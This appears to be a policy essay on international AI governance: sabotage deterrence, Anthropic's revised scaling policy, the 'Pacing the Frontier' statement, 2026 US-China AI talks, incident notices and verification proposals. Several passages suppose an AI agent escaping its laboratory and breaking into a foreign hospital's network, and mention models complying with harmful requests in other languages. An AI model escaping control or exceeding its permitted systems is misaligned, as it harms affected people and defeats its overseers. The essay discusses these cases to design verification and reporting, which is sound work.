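In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that fear of sabotage would deter states from seeking dominance through AI. In their view, a state would sabotage a rival's AI project, if it could, rather than let the rival gain overwhelming power. It might start with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, bomb data centres. They call this form of deterrence "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

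The threat of sabotage works only if the state making it can recognise a dangerous project in time and knows where to attack it. That state also has to reassure its rival that restraint will prevent an attack, since a rival that expects to be attacked anyway has no reason to hold back. Evidence about AI development could help, but some kinds could make an attack more likely.

Suppose a rival would lose 100 if a project either escaped control or gave its owner dominance, and would lose 20 by attacking. It attacks if it thinks the combined chance of these outcomes is above 20%. Without safety evidence, it estimates 15% for each, or 30% in total, so it would attack. Good safety evidence lowers its estimate for loss of control to 2% and the total to 17%, so it would hold back. But an AI that reliably obeys its owner is also a better weapon. If the same evidence raises the rival's estimate for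 dominance to 25%, the total is 27% and it would still attack.

A state that wants to avoid sabotage has to offer evidence that its models are limited in size and use, as well as safe. Better security could also alarm a rival. Defences that would stop a leading intelligence service take away the rival's quieter options, so it might attack earlier or use bombs instead. Registers of data centres help the rival confirm that nobody is making a bid for dominance, but they also give it a list of targets. Sabotage deterrence therefore makes states more reluctant to provide evidence that could prevent a mistaken attack.

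### Anthropic drops its promise to stop alone

Anthropic tried to lead by example with its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* in 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, replaced that commitment with plans the company expects to carry out whatever others do, and more ambitious industry-wide recommendations that it doesn't promise to follow alone. The policy warns that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

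Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both of which depend on competitors. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but it can stop delaying if it loses its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, and it will delay until it matches their precautions. Anthropic behaves here much like the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which can take more precautions when its lead is large.

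The promises are weakest when several developers are close together and none can prove it is careful. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Credible evidence from competitors would therefore reassure outsiders and could also trigger a promise to delay.

In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave a mixed account of its first two and a half years of leadership. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months, and the policy's ideas had informed laws in California, New York and the EU. The policy had also pushed Anthropic to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. But the company had hoped that a model reaching a danger threshold would persuade governments to act. Instead, its tests could no longer show that the biological risk was low, and couldn't show that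 it was high either. The federal government was slow to act, and some of the protections required at higher levels looked impossible for one company to achieve.

The employee who led the rewrite gives a more personal defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that a pause based on such unclear evidence would probably look like a false alarm, and that rigid promises can divert staff from more useful safety work. The employee doesn't rule out a future unilateral pause as a warning. The post also notes that METR's original proposal for such policies allowed a developer to continue if its rivals did, provided it openly admitted the danger.

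The critics' complaint is mostly about trust. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises from AI companies worthless. Anthropic's reasons may be good, but the critics have a point, because a company that promises to pause gives up nothing until it has to pause, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before then. Observers should give more credit for what the company did under the old policy, such as switching on stricter safeguards in May 2025.

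Anthropic has since softened the change. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. A later version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the two promises don't cover. This describes an attitude, and no outsider could show that Anthropic had broken it.

### What a leader gains and loses

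Anthropic's experience suggests that others copy written rules more readily than sacrifices. If a government develops a workable test first, other countries may adopt it as their standard, so its own companies won't have to adapt. If foreign regulators accept its examiners' results, those companies can also enter new markets without repeating every test. Allies have more reason to share chips or join a limit on training when they can see the leader keeping to that limit. None of these benefits requires a rival's trust, so a government can gain from going first even if the rival never responds.

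How much a developer loses by slowing down depends on the step it takes and the size of its lead. Publishing an incident log takes some staff time, whereas pausing a large training run leaves expensive chips idle. A developer six months ahead can spend two extra months on testing and stay ahead, but one with a three-week lead would fall behind.

When a competitor free-rides by copying a published safeguard, everyone is safer. Anthropic promises in its policy to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better protections if it could adopt them at no greater cost than the competitor did. But if a competitor uses the leader's pause to catch up, the leader loses time and may lose the lead to a less careful developer. Publishing safety methods can also reveal commercial secrets, because some techniques that make a model safer also make it more useful.

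A government may also choose a step for show, such as cancelling a project that had already failed. Observers can ask what the government would have done otherwise. But even a step that gives up little may be useful if it establishes a rule that other states later adopt, as the American renunciation of biological weapons did.

For most states, then, it makes sense to go first with steps that benefit them even if rivals don't reciprocate, such as better testing and incident reporting. Invitations in Osgood's style suit moderate, reversible sacrifices, such as a one-month delay. Long pauses and limits on training need a reciprocal agreement, unless the leading state is far ahead or believes that continuing would be too dangerous whatever its rivals do.

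### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, AI company employees accepted much of this reasoning in a public statement. *Pacing the Frontier* warns that automated AI research could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to back an international effort to build technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

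akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a saved copy of the launch-day list, counts 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By 4 August there were more than 1,300, according to a statement of support from a US congressman, Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition*. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

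Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape its wording and that he had discussed the need to pace development with White House officials. Altman also said that the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. That pause was unilateral, but competitors had little to match without outside evidence of what stopped and for how long.

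The signatories disagreed about what should follow. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

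Critics outside the companies objected to the statement for opposing reasons. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who welcomed the statement but accused it of "softpedaling" the extinction risk and wanted it to say "stop". Others feared that any international control would lead to tyranny, or suspected the companies of protecting their profits. Tim Fist noted that the statement didn't specify what the tools would be. This vagueness probably helped attract signatures, but a government could also claim to support the request while doing very little.

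There are large obstacles to acting on it. Axios reports that about 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and that American companies and officials fear losing the lead to China. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), experts say the companies want neutral, government-backed rules that let someone verify that everyone is slowing down at the same time.

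Five state legislators thought AI companies should act without waiting for the federal government. In September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on the companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. This could be faster than a treaty, but competitors that agree to slow down together may run into antitrust law, and an American framework wouldn't bind Chinese developers.

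Building the tools is the easier part to do alone. A government could pay for tests of network taps and sealed rooms in its own data centres and publish the designs without delaying any models. If a rival copied the designs, the rival's data centres would also become easier to check.

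## Use the evidence in talks between governments

A government that has tested inspection equipment in its own data centres can show a rival the results. Its diplomats could use that evidence to open talks, support a shared standard, prove that their country is keeping an agreement, or calm a crisis.

Opening talks takes the least proof. The rival only has to believe that a meeting would be worth its officials' time, and a candid account of a failed test may be enough. A shared standard requires a test that gives the same result whichever side runs it. Proving compliance is much harder, because the state has to show that its declarations are complete. In a crisis the evidence has to arrive within hours, so someone must have recorded it beforehand. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese hospital's network, the agent's logs could help convince Beijing that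 nobody had ordered the attack, and they would be far more convincing if China already held hashes of them.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. Accounts of what they agreed about AI differ, so the source of each account matters.

Before the Beijing summit in May, American officials said they would explore a regular channel for AI issues, after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could pose a worldwide cyber risk. *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (The Star, 2026) reports that Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, telling CNBC that the two countries would establish an AI safety protocol that covered who gets to use the technology, NOTUS reported. The Asia Society also reports an agreement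 to start talks, but the White House fact sheet on the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef and rare earths and doesn't mention AI.

In September, US and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls this the two countries' first AI dialogue, although the Biden administration had held one with China in Geneva in May 2024. On 24 September, Trump said AI would be a big topic at the summit, but that both he and China wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Within two days, both governments announced an agreement.

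The United States and China each published their own text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two governments set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese text says "AI", even though the White House said the two sides had agreed on the new term. The Americans promised another exchange "by November" and the Chinese promised one "in November". These differences are trivial, but a similar one in the definition of an incident could cause a serious dispute. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

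On 10 November Bessent said the United States expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips on 16 November, and the US and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that day that both leaders thought it good to have "minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026).

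Bessent was more specific on 20 November, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI shouldn't act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The first rule is broader than the second, and would seem to forbid the guns on some ships that can already fire at incoming missiles automatically.

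In China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The account mentions neither minimum guardrails nor a military agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported on 28 November that neither government had explained how the military understanding would work.

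| Item | Who confirmed it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both governments, in writing | Agreed in September |
| Incident channel | Both governments, in writing | Agreed in September, with no published definition of an incident |
| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent, before Shenzhen | Proposed, as an American expectation |
| Human involvement in military action | Bessent, after Shenzhen | Reported by one side, in two versions |
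| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump, in an interview | Reported by one side and undefined |
| Safety protocol | Bessent, in May | Reported by one side; the September agreement may be what became of it |

Outsiders can see whether officials meet, but none of these items includes a way to check what happens in a laboratory or a command centre. The military understanding would be the hardest to verify, because an observer can't tell whether an officer weighed a decision or approved a machine's recommendation in two seconds. Presidents Biden and Xi made a similar statement about nuclear weapons in November 2024, which nobody can verify either.

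### What an incident notice could prove

The incident channel is the most useful result so far, but Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other.

States could report AI escapes to each other much as they report nuclear accidents. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government made no public announcement until 28 April, after Swedish workers had detected the radiation. Within five months governments had negotiated a convention that requires a state to report any accident whose radiation could harm other countries, and to give its time, place and nature. An AI notice could include the model's name, when it escaped, which systems it reached and whether it was still running. The victim could check much of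 this against its own records. The sender could leave out how the model had escaped, since a rival might use the same route to break in.

Return to the hospital example, and suppose Beijing initially sees a 30% chance that the attack was deliberate. It thinks Washington would send a prompt notice after 80% of accidents, and after 20% of deliberate attacks as a cover story. A notice would lower its estimate to

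0.3 × 0.2 ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 10%

But if no notice came, the estimate would rise to about 63%. Once a rival expects to hear about accidents, silence looks like guilt.

Washington might be silent only because it didn't know about an accident, much as OpenAI allegedly didn't know about the Hugging Face attack until the victim told it. If slow detection or reporting by American developers meant that only 40% of accidents led to a prompt notice, a notice would lower Beijing's estimate only to 18%. A government that wants foreigners to believe its notices therefore needs fast incident reporting at home.

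The AI channel also depends on each government answering when the other calls. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China had declined a call from the US defence secretary. Regular test messages would show that the channel works technically, and joint drills would give officials practice in using it, but neither can guarantee that a government will answer when it is angry.

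### What each government wants and suspects

Bessent says the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He also says American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is still the H200, which Bessent calls second-tier. The November restrictions also cover chips in other countries' data centres, where Chinese customers can rent computing power.

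Export controls make some evidence harder to obtain. An observer would want Chinese companies to declare the computing power they rent abroad, but a company has good reason to hide these rentals if it expects Washington to cut off its supplier. Beijing could also suspect that a chip register proposed for verification was really meant to enforce the controls.

American accusations of distillation cause a similar problem. Examiners would like to exchange transcripts of what their models did so that they can compare test methods in detail. But a rival could use long transcripts from a strong model as training data, so the US government may prefer to share tasks, settings and scores instead.

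China presents itself as a supporter of international rules. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson says China wants to keep talking to the United States and that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. A safety proposal made in the same week as new chip controls will strengthen Beijing's suspicion that safety is an excuse to hold back Chinese industry.

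China also has domestic rules it could offer as evidence. Since August 2023 it has required companies to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments. The rules show that the state can make developers submit to checks. But much of the required testing concerns forbidden content, and a foreign observer can learn little from the rules about whether a model could help someone make a weapon or escape its developer's control. If Beijing released the method and results of one assessment of a dangerous ability, foreign experts could examine them.

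### Cooperation, or competition by other means?

Supporters of limited cooperation can point to dangers that neither country wants. An escaped AI agent may attack either of them, and a government that mistakes an accident for an attack could retaliate. Talks also require very little of either country. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, considers the long-term prospects promising and credits the May summit with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework. Analysts cited by CBS News thought the September summit produced no major breakthrough, but that its working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

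*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, assesses possible topics by whether working together on them would advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. It finds verification mechanisms and shared protocols suitable. This makes sense because a country that helps design a seal or a testing procedure can understand it without seeing the other country's models.

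Sceptics can argue that both governments use the talks to compete. In their view, the United States learns how China tests its models while restricting its chips, China gains time to build its own chip industry, and both leaders look responsible to voters and foreign governments. Bessent noted that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reported that nobody had signed anything on guardrails in May. Trump's position has also been unstable. On the day he endorsed minimum guardrails, he said he opposed strong regulation that would "control and suppress" the technology. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts expect the chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and politics in Washington to test the improved relations.

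The record of 2026 fits both views, since a government that only wanted to compete could have agreed to everything in the September texts. It would be more revealing if one government used the incident channel to report an embarrassing accident that the other hadn't noticed. The sceptics have a strong case against relying on these talks to restrain anyone, but a much weaker one against holding them, because even committed competitors benefit from not mistaking an accident for an attack.

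### How a practice becomes a norm

A practice can become a norm if states repeat it until others expect it. Under international law, the norm can bind states that never signed a treaty, but only if most states follow it because they believe the law requires it. AI safety practices are far from meeting that condition.

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, promised to cooperate on AI's risks but did not agree to let anyone check their work. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish frameworks explaining which risks they would consider intolerable. In a ministers' statement there, 27 countries agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, but China did not sign. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the main declaration, but the United States and Britain refused.

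Publishing safety frameworks spread further than the diplomatic consensus did, and California made it a legal duty. In 2025 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board discussed checking such promises in its brief on verifying frontier AI. The brief gives governments a common vocabulary, but as scientific advice it doesn't oblige any state to admit an examiner.

Incident notices may have a better chance of becoming a norm than inspections, because they take little effort to send and the victim often knows about the accident anyway. Naval agreements offer a precedent. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to stop their warships and aircraft from harassing each other, and their navies met every year to review incidents. Twenty-one Pacific navies, including those of the United States and China, adopted a voluntary code for unplanned encounters in 2014. The wider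 code took 42 years and didn't end dangerous encounters, but it gave captains a shared standard to hold each other to. If the United States and China sent each other AI incident notices for a few years, other governments could copy the format and ask to receive the notices too.

### What countries without frontier AI can demand

An agreement between the United States and China could leave other countries uninformed. If the hospital in the earlier example were in Kenya, the Kenyan government would have no channel to use. States without frontier AI have good reason to demand copies of notices about incidents that affect them, and warnings about weaknesses in models that their citizens use. They can also ask for results from tests run in their own languages, since a model that refuses a harmful request in English may comply with it in Swahili.

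Countries without advanced AI laboratories can still have considerable influence. The Netherlands and Taiwan supply essential parts of the chip industry, Malaysia hosts data centres, and India is a large market. A small country that demanded an audit on its own might achieve nothing except losing access to the model. A group of countries could recognise one certificate, pay for a shared team of examiners and require the certificate for government contracts. The examiners wouldn't need the model weights for most of this work.

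These countries can press their demands at the UN. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a 40-member international scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither covers military AI or can force a developer to open its records. China's support for the UN as the main channel appeals to countries that the bilateral talks exclude, and Roytburg notes that Beijing is also courting them with open-source AI. Those countries could fairly ask China to provide safety evidence along with the models. However, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI. This opposition makes a common certificate for buyers more realistic than a global regulator.

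### Four proposals and the proof they need

Proposals for international cooperation on AI range from telephone calls to a halt in development.

| Proposal | What a state would promise | Proof it needs | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | To report serious accidents | Logs that the victim can compare with its own | Accidents that nobody else notices |
| Shared test methods | To test models in an agreed way | Matching results on published models | Secret models |
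| Conditional safety treaty | To admit auditors to large projects, and pause if the risk is too high | Chip accounts, and audits of models, security and management | Disputes over what risk is acceptable |
| MIRI's draft agreement | To stop large training runs and some research | Control of nearly all AI chips, and checks on researchers | Small hidden sites and secret research |

Negotiators could start on shared test methods with published models, as the AI safety institutes did with Llama.

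Scholefield, Martin and Barten propose the conditional treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Any project above a set amount of computing would need close oversight, and a network of AI safety institutes could pause it if the risk was unacceptable. Governments should find this easier to accept than a general halt because safe development could continue. But a judgement about risk is harder to verify than a chip count. Even METR and Anthropic had different reasons for reaching the same conclusion about Anthropic's models, and rival governments would have much less in common. Neither the US nor China is likely to let a body it doesn't control pause its leading company's work.

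MIRI's draft, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, avoids many of these judgements by setting fixed limits. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ FLOP in the earlier examples, and would move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored sites. On the earlier assumptions about chip performance, about 80 hidden H100s could complete a forbidden run in a year, and 10,000 could do it in three days. China's chip count is uncertain by about 3 million, so inspectors would need far better chip records than anyone has now. They would also need a way to find researchers who develop better algorithms on a few permitted chips.

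The authors accept such intrusive checks because they think superintelligence could cause human extinction. A government that shares this view may reasonably prefer an imperfect halt to a race, while a skeptical government will see enormous sacrifices and a high risk of cheating. Better inspection equipment would reduce the risk of cheating, but it wouldn't settle how dangerous superintelligence is.

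### One offer and three possible replies

Suppose Washington wants to turn the exchange of testing practices that Bessent hopes for into something both sides can check. It chooses a test of whether AI agents stay within the computer systems they have permission to use. Both countries face the danger of agents going beyond those systems, and the test reveals little about how to build a stronger model.

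1. Through the dialogue, the United States announces that on 1 March it will publish the test and its results for a downloadable American model.
2. It invites China to publish results for a downloadable Chinese model by 1 May.
3. Each country's examiners repeat the other's test on the same weights.
4. If the results match, the United States will let Chinese examiners watch a sealed test of an unreleased model, provided that China offers the same.

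The two sides have to decide beforehand what counts as a match. If each team draws 400 tasks at random from a large pool and the model passes about 60% of them, two honestly reported scores could differ by up to about 7 percentage points by chance. With 2,500 tasks each, the margin falls to under 3 points. A larger difference would be a reason to compare settings before accusing anyone of cheating. Matching scores would show only that both sides can run the same test, not how either country's secret models behave.

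Before making the offer, Washington thinks there is a 40% chance that China seriously wants to cooperate. It expects a serious government to match the step 70% of the time and an unserious one to do so 20% of the time. If China agrees and publishes its results, Washington's estimate rises to 70%, and the sealed test can go ahead.

If China refuses, the estimate falls to 20%. But timing affects how much Washington can learn from a refusal. If the United States had announced new chip controls three days earlier, even a serious Chinese government might match the step only 30% of the time, and an unserious one 10%. A refusal would then lower the estimate only from 40% to 34%. Washington should therefore avoid making the offer just after a hostile move, or at least give the answer little weight.

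China could also make a counteroffer, such as a detailed report on a past incident or the same test under UN supervision. The United States should accept if outsiders could check the alternative about as well as the original proposal, which rules out a promise of further discussion.

If China refuses, Washington should still publish its test, because it helps other countries and reveals nothing secret. It should withhold the sealed test, ask for China's reasons and repeat the offer a few months later. It shouldn't treat the refusal as a breach, because China promised nothing. Singapore or Brazil could then run the published test on both models. If the scores matched the American ones, Beijing would find it harder to dismiss the method as an American invention.
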